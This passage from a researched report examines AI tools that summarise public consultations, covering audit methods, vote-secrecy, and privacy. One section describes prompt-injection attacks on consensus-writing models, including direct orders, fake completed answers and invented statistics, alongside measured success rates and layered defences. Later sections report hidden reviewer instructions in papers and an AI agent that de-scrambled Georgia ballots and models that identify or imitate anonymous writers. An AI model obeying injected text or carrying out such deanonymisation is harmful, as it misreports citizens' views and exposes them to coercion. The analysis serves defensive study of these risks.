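The ranking depends on who belongs to which group, though, and Gelauff could not reproduce the groups from the exported votes. Polis could fix this by publishing the earlier groupings that each new one builds on.

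A more basic limit is that clicks don't record reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that voting on short statements may miss the reasoning people need to reach agreement. They work mainly at Google DeepMind, which tried a different approach with the Habermas Machine.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with written opinions instead of clicks. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each participant spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground. Participants ranked these and wrote criticisms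 of the top one, which the machine used to write new versions. Participants ranked the new versions, then chose between the best first draft and the best revision.

The system contains two language models. One writes a large number of candidate statements. The other reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the candidates. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Suppose five residents have written about the road, and the machine has three candidates:

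| Resident | Predicted first choice | Predicted second choice | Predicted third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | permanent closure | weekend closure | no closure |
| Ben | no closure | weekend closure | permanent closure |
| Carla | permanent closure | weekend closure | no closure |
| Dan | weekend closure | no closure | permanent closure |
| Ella | weekend closure | permanent closure | no closure |

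Weekend closure beats permanent closure by three to two and no closure by four to one, so it wins. But if the model predicted Ella's ranking wrongly and she actually prefers permanent closure to weekend closure, permanent closure should have beaten both alternatives by three to two. Nobody could spot this mistake by reading the winning statement. Ella could catch it if the machine showed her the predicted ranking and let her correct it, as the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues suggests. In the experiments, people ranked statements themselves, but only the ones the machine had put forward.

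To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one person in each group at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators.

People may prefer a statement because it is better written, so their preference is weak evidence that it is accurate. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

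The researchers therefore measured the treatment of minorities directly. They used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the proposal. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The machine's first drafts were 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's, which matched the minority's share of the group. After the criticisms, this rose to 36%, more than the minority's share.

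This result is encouraging, but the measure is rough. The software's placement of people's opinions correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings of their positions. The measure also shows which side a statement favours but not which reasons it includes. A statement could give opponents of the road closure exactly their share of the weight without mentioning anybody's hospital appointments.

In a group of five, everyone can look for her own view in the AI's summary. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with 1,000 participants, it is hard to tell even whether a statement includes opinions that nobody expressed. They propose having the AI write one statement for each of 100 "tables" of ten people, combine those into ten statements, and then combine the ten into one. Each participant could check her own table's statement and follow it through the two rounds of combining.

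Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale, and it could make omissions worse. If one person at each of 100 tables raises the same concern, all 100 table statements could leave it out because each table sees it as one person's worry.

### Whose opinions go missing?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a larger test, which used 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people rated them. The researchers used most of the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how well a person with a given opinion would say a summary represented her. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 language models.

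The models performed similarly, with average scores from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores improved as they received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

The researchers also collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said yes less well, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI is changing people's lives. The larger gap is about the same as the difference between the best and worst models, so the choice of model may matter less than whether somebody's opinion is common.

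Software also identified the 10% of opinions with the most unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Fewer than a tenth of the people in the two minorities belonged to both. Those who felt alone often wrote tentatively but said fairly ordinary things, while those with unusual ideas often didn't realise it. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap almost disappeared, so the small size of the minorities doesn't explain it.

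These gaps are only as reliable as DeliberationJudge. Its scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. General-purpose models did worse at rating the summaries. Their correlation with people's ratings never rose above 0.4 on any measure, and the best model averaged about 0.20. Human disagreement probably explains some of the mismatch, since only one person rated each item and another might have rated it differently.

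Still, letting one language model certify another's summary would be unwise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a separate test, based on 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated models' answers.

### Sorting comments for the government

Tools like Consult attach one or more themes to every reply, which makes them easier to check than tools that only write prose. The results of a check depend heavily on how the evaluators do it.

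Consult's first live test was on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) reports that six officials reviewed the themes Consult assigned and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. The officials' corrections barely changed the order of the most common themes.

Consult often missed reasons that weren't on its list of themes. The officials used the label "Other" 793 times, mainly for points that the list didn't cover, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Without their corrections, the record would have shown that these people gave no reason, though at least some of them gave an unexpected one. The officials sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for general complaints,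 so the true number of missed reasons is lower than these counts suggest. But unique reasons, like the hospital appointments, are the most likely to be lost this way.

*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, describes a later, much larger test on a consultation about disability benefits. In that test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.816. When two people reviewed the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

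The design of the test favours that conclusion, because all the reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose two reviewers each change the themes on a fifth of the responses, chosen independently. Each agrees with Consult on 80% of the responses, but they agree with each other on only about 64%, unless they happen to make the same changes. Consult would come out ahead even if every change the reviewers made was right.

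Consult's scores also varied widely for replies sent through a campaign website. In the first round, it scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86. Officials may have improved the list of themes in between, but such a large jump suggests that the score also depends on how people review.

The transport ministry used a better method for its own tool. According to Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the ministry tested it both against people who hadn't seen its answers and against people who were editing them:

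| What the evaluators measured | People worked without seeing the tool's answers | People edited the tool's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool also found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for matching themes to replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different questions, so anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may not explain the whole difference. The lower figures are the safer guide. They are still respectable because, on the questions where the ministry could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It seems reasonable to use these tools for a first sort, but an official approving their output on screen is a weak safeguard.

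### Links back to the comments

These tools already label each comment, so a council could publish the labels beside the comments or let people log in to see their own. The resident would see that the tool had labelled her comment "traffic" and "local shops" but not "access to healthcare", and could ask for a correction.

This lets the resident resolve disputes by pointing to her own stored words, which anyone can read. Voters like Ann can't do the same because they can't prove which button they pressed. Some disagreements about what the words mean would remain, and a council could settle those by adding the label the resident asks for.

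Zaghouani proposes linking every clause of a summary to the comments that influenced it. Software would find comments similar in meaning to the clause, then regenerate the summary without them and check whether the clause still appeared. A participant could ask which parts of the summary her comment had influenced and get an answer with a confidence score.

This design has not been tested, and its deletion step works poorly for popular opinions. If 500 people complain about parking, deleting any one of their comments will change nothing, even though the comments together are why the report mentions parking. The software would have to delete all 500 at once to show their effect. A clause might also disappear by chance, because a model can produce different text each time.

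Links from a summary to the original comments help readers spot exaggeration. If the summary says that many residents fear for local shops, and the link leads to three comments, a reader can see the problem. But links don't help readers spot omissions, because a summary that never mentions the hospital has no link to the comments about it.

Consult also seems to omit themes more often than it wrongly assigns them. Reviewers in the Scottish test added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and in the disability benefits test they added almost three times as many as they removed. Reviewers may apply labels more generously than Consult does, but either way, participants' responses are missing themes that a reviewer thought they should have.

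### Running the model again

If the council publishes the comments and the instructions it gave the model, outsiders can produce their own summaries. The transport ministry does something similar internally. Its tool runs the model several times and assigns a theme to a reply only if most runs agree, which made the tool more accurate.

Agreement between models shows that a result is stable, but not that it is right. The 18 models in the study of 3,000 opinions tended to neglect the same kinds of people, so a majority vote among them would probably neglect those people too. Rerunning the models would also repeat the effect of any hostile instructions hidden in the comments.

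Reruns are more useful for catching a summary that somebody has altered. If access to the hospital appears in 19 out of 20 independent summaries but not in the council's, the council should explain the omission. A single rerun that differs from the council's summary is only weak evidence of alteration.

A council could use cryptography to show which model it used. It would publish a hash of the model and its instructions before the consultation closed. Afterwards, a zero-knowledge proof could show that this model, with these instructions, produced this summary from the published comments, without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes it impractical for the largest models. Running the model on special chips that sign a record of the program they ran takes less computing power than producing a proof, but people then have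 to trust the chips' manufacturer.

Either method needs help from the model's owner. The transport ministry's tool uses Google's Gemini models, and Consult has used an OpenAI model. One risk DSIT lists is that it is hard to explain how such models reach their conclusions. A proof would not remove that risk, because it would show what ran but not why the model ignored a comment.

A valid proof could also accompany an unfair summary. If the instructions told the model to play down complaints, the proof would confirm that it had followed them, so the council has to publish the instructions themselves as well as their hash. A dishonest official could run the model 50 times and publish the summary he liked best. To prevent this, the council could take the model's random numbers from a public lottery held after the deadline. For an ordinary consultation, publishing the comments and letting critics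 run their own models seems better value.

### Asking participants to approve the summary

A council could also show its draft to the people who commented and revise it in response to their criticisms. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest that this improves the text. In three large sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then showed some of them revisions that ignored their criticisms. Participants ranked these revisions lower than the ones that used the criticisms.

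A high overall approval rate can hide a serious omission. If 900 of 1,000 participants approve a summary, the 100 who object could be everyone who wrote about the hospital. The council should report approval separately for people who raised each of the main concerns. Zaghouani would also let each participant challenge three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people whose views are rare. Each draft would have to include a line about remaining disagreements, and a person would have to approve a statement before it became final.

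People also approve the text after reading it, which may have changed their minds. In the Habermas Machine experiments, groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement, while groups that only read one another's opinions did not. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did.

These shifts may be part of good deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements caused them. But people who have changed their minds are no longer good judges of whether a statement reports what they first wrote. Someone has to check the statement against the original comments.

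### A random audit

In a random audit, people label a sample of the comments without seeing the tool's labels. The council should publish a hash of all the tool's labels before a public lottery picks the sample. The order matters for the same reason as in the Benaloh challenge. If officials knew the sample in advance, they could correct the labels for only those comments.

Suppose the tool has misfiled 3% of the 10,000 comments. Each randomly chosen comment has a 97% chance of being correctly filed, so the chance that 100 of them are all correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit of 100 comments would therefore miss every error about one time in twenty. Rarer errors need larger samples:

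| Share of comments misfiled | Chance that 100 checks find no errors | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 74% | 998 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the consultation, so 100 checks work about as well for 100,000 comments as for 10,000. The checks also take little staff time. The transport ministry's reviewers needed one to five hours per 100 responses when they read samples to check its tool's list of themes.

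A random sample of all the comments is much worse at catching errors that affect a small group. Suppose that, in Weinberg's transit example, the tool has misfiled 60 of the 200 comments about the immigrant neighbourhood and no others. Those 60 are only 0.6% of all the comments, so 100 random checks would miss all of them about 55% of the time. Ten random checks among the 200 comments would miss them only about 3% of the time. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from comments that mention a particular place or group, and from those that the tool filed as giving no reason. Community organisations could suggest where to look.

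Auditors should check whether the errors lean in one direction, because an error alone doesn't show that anybody cheated. Suppose they check 400 comments and find that the tool counted 30 opponents as supporters and 10 supporters as opponents. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a tilt that strong towards the proposal would occur about once in 900 audits. The cause might still be innocent, such as a model that misreads sarcasm, but the council would need to correct the figures either way.

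The existing evaluations don't answer this question. The transport ministry found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and the Incubator found none between disabled and non-disabled people. A tool could pass both tests and still make most of its errors in the government's favour. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, Consult's developers are still testing the tool on a small number of live consultations, so they have time to add a check for errors that favour the government.

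Auditors who check the labels also need to compare them with the wording of the final report. The transport ministry encourages its officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because people who reply to consultations are not typical of the public. This is a sensible reason to keep percentages out of the main text, but "a dominant view" is hard to prove wrong. Officials could keep the cautious wording and publish the counts in an annex.

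## Can one participant's text take control of the summary?

Suppose one of the 10,000 comments on the road closure contains a sentence telling the language model to report broad support for the closure. If the model follows that instruction, it misreports the other 9,999 comments, whereas a forged ballot only adds one vote to a total. This attack is called prompt injection. It needs no malware, stolen password or access to the server, so anyone who can submit a comment can try it.

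### One stream of text

The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers in the same way for the council's instructions and the public's comments. Nothing in those numbers marks whether a word came from the instructions or a comment, as *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets out formally.

Developers usually put markers around the comments and tell the model to treat the text between them as material to summarize. This helps, but the markers are only more text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports experiments on four kinds of model, in which a passage's style determined the role the model assigned to it, such as user or assistant, and the markers did not provide a reliable boundary. A model can therefore follow a participant's comment if it sounds like an instruction. According to *A Lifecycle and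 Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), markers and warnings "do not create a hard security boundary".

### An attack on consensus statements

In a chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo tested such attacks on opinions from a real deliberation, a 2023 British experiment with the Habermas Machine. Small groups in that experiment wrote opinions on questions such as whether to build more nuclear power stations. For a sample covering 62 questions, the researchers gave a model a group's three to six opinions and asked for a consensus statement. They then replaced one opinion with an attack and asked again.

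They wrote 40 attack texts, eight each of five kinds: direct orders to the model, claims that the group could never agree, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements, and invented statistics. They tested half and kept the rest to train a defence. Some versions told the model to abandon its task. Others began with a fake finished answer, so that the task appeared to be over, and then set a new one. Each attack pushed either for or against the proposal.

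To define the correct verdict, the researchers used a small classifier to mark every opinion and statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. In tests, it matched a larger model's labels 98% of the time. If more than half of the group took one position, that was the correct verdict. If exactly half agreed and fewer than half disagreed, the verdict was "agree", and the reverse held for disagreement. Everything else counted as ambiguous. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had reached the correct verdict before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

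They tried seven small models, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and a pair of Swiss universities, and all were vulnerable. The table shows how often the attack moved a statement to its own side:

| Statement before the attack | Attack for the proposal | Attack against the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most statements. Emotional appeals, false experts and false statistics changed fewer, so the models seem more vulnerable to commands than to bad arguments. In an earlier version of the study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) found that statements about education and the environment were easier to shift than those about tax and public spending.

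Attacks also succeeded more often when they matched the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than those of left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party. The study doesn't establish why. If the pattern holds, equal numbers of attackers on both sides would not cancel each other out.

Part of the effect is probably arithmetic. Suppose two of four people support the road closure and two oppose it, so the correct verdict is ambiguous. If an attack replaces one opponent's opinion, two supporters and one opponent remain. A model that ignored the attack and counted correctly would then report agreement, and the study would count the attack as successful. In a group of five split three to two, one person in the majority could also reverse the result by honestly changing her mind. The study reports no comparison between attacks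 and honest changes of opinion, so it can't show how far an attacker's influence exceeded one participant's fair share. But commands worked better than arguments for the same position, which suggests that they had some extra influence.

Matching the majority verdict is also a debatable test of a summary. Without any attack, 56% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match it, nor did 63% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models may be bad at counting, but a mediator might also deliberately write a cautious statement for a group split three to two. The attack figures cover only the cases in which the model's statement matched the majority before the attack.

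### Three layers of defence

The researchers then built a defence for Llama 3.1 8B. First, another language model reads each opinion separately and, if the opinion tries to steer the AI, replaces it with a note that it was deleted. Second, software reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, so the participant's own wording never reaches the model that writes the statement. Third, the researchers rewarded good answers to train that model to list each participant's position, count the positions and apply the majority rule before writing.

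| Defence | Statements that failed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten points. Since nearly all the attacks had been removed, most of the remaining failures must have come from the model's difficulty in reporting the genuine opinions. The 57.9% figure therefore overstates how often an attacker took control.

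Teaching the model to count reduced failures the most. Two standard defences against prompt injection, which train a model to prefer the answer it gives when it is not under attack, left failure rates of 46% to 47%. An untrained model with a calculator failed 29.6% of the time. Once each opinion has a label, ordinary software can count the labels exactly, but a model still has to write a statement that fits the result.

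Even the full defence fails about one time in five. Between 27% and 29% of the statements that should have reported disagreement became ambiguous, a milder error than reporting agreement. About 21% of the statements that should have been ambiguous moved to agreement even when the attack argued against the proposal, which looks more like noise than an effect of the attack. The training instructions may have added to the errors because they count an exact half in favour as "disagree", which contradicts the study's own standard.

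The defence also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had attacked. If all of those changes were errors, the defence would do more harm than good unless attackers reached more than about 28% of groups. In the earlier version, the rate of needless changes rose above 50% for groups that leaned moderately towards disagreement.

Real attackers would also adapt. Most of the test attacks were easy to spot because they referred openly to the consensus statement, and the thesis acknowledges that attackers could practise against any published detector. Invented statistics are harder still to detect, because people also put wrong figures in sincere opinions. A detector that deleted those opinions would censor residents for being mistaken. A council that used a detector would have to tell people when it removed their comments and let them object. Otherwise an opponent could send an obvious injection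 in a campaign's name to get the campaign's real comments removed.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Prompt injection has already reached peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. Some reviewers paste the papers into a chatbot, and some authors have tried to exploit this. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports on 18 papers found online with instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. In most of them the instructions demanded praise or acceptance, but in three they specified which strengths to emphasise and which trivial faults to mention.

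One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin replies that a real trap would have used an instruction that didn't benefit the author. The 18 papers are a minimum, since authors could remove the hidden text before posting a paper publicly. They also don't show that any paper benefited from the hidden text, and in Lin's test it had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

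*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions on 898 papers and 12 models. The researchers altered a font so that a person saw a harmless line, such as a copyright notice, while the software read an instruction to be positive. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the score 76% of the time for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but only 9.5% for the newer GPT-5.4. So a council's choice of model matters a great deal, and some developers have made substantial progress against crude commands.

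Less conspicuous requests may still get through. In 2026, the organisers of a large machine learning conference hid an instruction in every paper they sent out for review, telling any AI reviewer to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that most leading models complied more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

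The models may have complied so readily because including a phrase doesn't conflict with writing a fair review. An attacker in a consultation might likewise do better with a modest request about emphasis than with a demand to reverse the result, and officials would be less likely to notice it.

Hidden text is poor evidence of who put it there. Another conference, NeurIPS, copied the method. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who found the instructions when he converted a paper to another format, and who initially rejected the paper because he blamed its authors.

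Manipulation can also be hard to define. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) covers attempts to raise an AI reviewer's score by changing only a paper's presentation, and notes that a higher score doesn't by itself show whether the change was manipulation or clearer writing. The same problem arises in consultations. If a resident learns that the model picks up comments with numbered points, she does nothing wrong by numbering hers, but her comment may get more attention than a neighbour's rambling one.

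### An old mistake without its old repair

Programs have mistakenly run data as commands for decades. In the 2010 Washington, D.C., test, one ballot's file name was enough to take over every other ballot. But the right quotation marks in the server's code would have closed that hole. Developers fixed a similar flaw in databases, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data.

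David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same kind of repair for language models. He explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no separate category of data to protect. He compares it to an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into misusing its powers, and suggests that prompt injection may never go away entirely.

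The best models resist most attempts but not all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people tried 272,000 times to make 13 leading models misbehave through outside text. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), organisers were still running contests of this kind in August 2026.

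Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can test attempts before submitting one. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 200 versions at home would have about a 63% chance of finding one that worked, and could submit only that one. A council that publishes its model and instructions makes this testing easier. If it published only a hash of the instructions until the deadline, attackers would have to guess the instructions when testing.

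Limiting what a successful attack can do is more reliable. David C cites the rule that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger. In a consultation, a stranger is entitled to have her own comment counted. If the model labels each comment in a separate request and ordinary software adds up the labels, an injected comment can at worst cause only its own label to be wrong.

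The steps in which a model reads many comments together are more exposed to manipulation. One reply could distort the list of topics that Consult drafts and then uses to sort everyone else's replies. Civil servants who edit the list should check it against a sample of the original replies, because a missing topic is hard to notice from the list alone.

Written summaries are the hardest to protect. The thesis suggests summarising in stages, much like the "tables" that Tessler and colleagues proposed, which would confine a single attack to one group. But if the council divided 10,000 comments at random into 100 batches, an attacker with many identities could reach more than half of the batches with about 71 injected comments. The same number of forged ballots out of 10,000 would rarely change the result of a vote. Members of a small deliberation could at least read their own group's statement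 and reject it. In a large consultation, officials could write the summary themselves from the counts.

A council can also make injections easier to find. It can accept comments as plain text, which prevents people from hiding text with white lettering or doctored fonts. For attachments, Lin suggests comparing the text that software extracts from the file with the text visible in an image of the page. If the council then publishes exactly what the model received, anyone can search it for sentences addressed to the model rather than the council. Unlike malware that deletes itself, an injected comment stays in the published record.

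## Can people who write in their own words be protected from exposure and pressure?

If a council publishes every comment it receives, residents can check that theirs are included and anyone can search for hidden instructions to the model, but employers can also look for what their staff wrote. Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because their wording, or even the boxes they ticked, can identify them.

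### A signature made of answers

Suppose the council's road consultation is a form with ten questions and four possible answers to each. The owner of a delivery company wants the road to stay open. He tells his drivers how to answer the two questions about that, and gives each driver a different sequence of answers to the other eight. The council publishes one row of answers per person, without names. The owner searches the file for each driver's sequence, and if one is missing, he knows which driver disobeyed.

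Eight questions with four options each allow 65,536 sequences of answers, enough to give every driver at one company a different one. All ten questions allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. If 10,000 other people answered at random, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them matched a particular driver's answers. Real answers cluster, but the owner can choose a combination that nobody would pick sincerely. On Polis, fifty statements with three choices each allow 3⁵⁰ patterns, or about 7 × 10²³. Free text allows a practically unlimited number, since the owner can tell a driver to mention a detail such as her grandmother's greenhouse.

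A consultation that publishes individual responses therefore can't be receipt-free, because a participant can always prove what she sent. Estonia's remedy, letting people vote again, wouldn't help either, since the owner would see that the response he ordered was missing. If identity checks are weak enough for one person to respond several times, a driver can send the response the owner wants and then send her real answers. A personhood credential that allowed one response each would stop Sybil attacks, but it would also stop her from doing this.

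An authority can defeat the trick by publishing only the totals for each question. The encrypted addition in the three-vote election does this, but a system that shuffles whole ballots and then decrypts and publishes them does not. If Polis published only totals, outsiders could no longer check its groups, because they need complete rows to recalculate them.

Answer patterns can also expose people without anyone planning it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* draws on open data from a Brazilian experiment in which volunteers chose among 67 policies and reported their sex, age, location and politics. A neighbour who knew that someone had taken part might need little more than her age and town to find her row in the data. A classic study found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

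### Recognising a writer

People who write in their own words may reveal who they are without meaning to. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of possible authors or writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. One of the experimenters had helped to run the conference and could check the answers.

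Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. When the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The results for other kinds of writing depended heavily on how much the author had published:

| Author of the text | How often Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year | 69% |
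| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with none | 2% |
| Fiction writer with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |

Most people who comment on a road closure are probably in the bottom half of this table. A local journalist, or someone who argues on the town forum every evening, is much more exposed. An attacker can also use the model's confidence to decide which guesses to trust. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or higher.

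An attacker can also give the model information it lacks. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, narrowed the possible authors of each anonymous scientific paper to about two on average. The true author was among them 61.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for human judges. An employer with thirty staff already has a short list of suspects and years of their emails, and may punish someone without being certain.

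In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave the agent a summary of each user's posts with direct identifiers removed. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system found 45% of them, and 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. These people had not hidden who they were, so more careful users would be harder to find.

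A comment's content can identify its author without any AI. A landlord who reads that a tenant has damp behind the boiler and a baby with asthma will know which flat the comment is about. These details also make the comment worth reading.

A match doesn't prove who wrote a text, because a model that recognises a writer may be able to imitate her. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only their usernames and the forum. For 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it then attributed at least one of its two imitations to that user. Somebody could frame a colleague this way, and the writer of a real complaint could deny writing it by claiming that someone had imitated her.

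Developers could train models to refuse such requests, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused for under 2% of the texts when the researchers used the companies' programming interfaces. Stricter refusals are possible, since Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the same request went through Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 through the programming interface. But stricter refusals would not stop an attacker who split the work into innocent-looking steps such as summarising and searching.

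### Putting Georgia's ballots back in order

Georgia's voters choose on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. The state makes available a file of every scanned ballot, without names and in scrambled order, so that outsiders can check the count. In October 2022, researchers showed that Dominion Voting Systems scanners scrambled the ballots by a fixed rule that anyone could reverse. A corrected version of the software was certified in March 2023, but Georgia did not install it.

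In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Max Springer (2026), a Princeton mathematician with no background in security, describes giving the 2022 paper to a $20 AI coding agent, a program that writes code, runs it and fixes its own mistakes. He also gave it two public records from the May 2026 primary, the ballot file and the list of early voters. Without objecting to the task, the agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots within a few hours. These were 98.9% of the ballots cast in person in 114 of the 139 counties he examined.

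The order of the ballots alone doesn't link them to names, so the agent worked out the day each ballot was cast and sorted ballots and voters into matching groups. If three Democrats from one precinct voted on the same day, the agent could tell which three ballots were theirs, but not which ballot belonged to whom. If only one Democrat from a precinct voted that day, the agent could tell which ballot was hers. This was the case for about 1% of early in-person voters.

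To separate the rest, Springer obtained scanner logs and check-in records for some polling places. In Heard County, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a single ballot each and placed the others within a single swap. It got similar results with 1,860 voters at a busy site in Cherokee County. A reader objected in a comment on the post that people don't scan their ballots in the order they check in, and that one voter who left without voting would spoil every later match. Springer also couldn't test his matches without exposing somebody.

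One voter, Glover (2026), has since confirmed a match. *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* reports that a stranger, with Glover's written consent, correctly told him every choice he had made in May. One correct match can't show how often such matches are wrong, but this one came three days before the November election, about three months after the state had told counties to withhold the revealing data. Glover says it required only records that anyone could download.

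The flaw didn't let anyone change a vote. In August, AJC (2026), Atlanta's main newspaper, reported no evidence that anyone else had tried to exploit it for harm. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office said that matching still took a fair amount of guessing and that the new instructions should make matching impossible.

In August, a member of Georgia's State Election Board proposed a rule, published as the Secretary of State's *Ballot Secrecy* (2026), that would have required updated software by 15 September. The agency's lawyer replied that the state hadn't certified or paid for the update and that installing it would take months. Brumback (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, that the board rejected the rule. One member who voted against it pointed out that revealing someone's vote is a felony.

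The Republican Party then asked the board to make poll workers shuffle the paper ballots before scanning them. Two Republican members criticised the idea, and it failed to win support (Thanawala, 2026, *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*).

Marilyn Marks, whose group had raised the alarm, objected to withholding records because insiders and vendors would still have them. She wanted the state to stop recording the information. Her argument seems right, and it applies to consultations too, since a council can't leak the time of each comment if it never stores it. David Jefferson, replying to Springer's post, suggested storing ballots sorted by their contents, which would erase the order of voting. A council could likewise publish comments in alphabetical order without making them harder to check.

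### Who would put pressure on a participant?

Brumback says that family members, employers, political organisations and government officials might coerce voters. They could also pressure participants in a consultation, though usually for other reasons, since a husband gains little by dictating one comment among 10,000. Sterling argued that even in elections, postal ballots would be an easier target for vote buying and coercion than Georgia's scanners.

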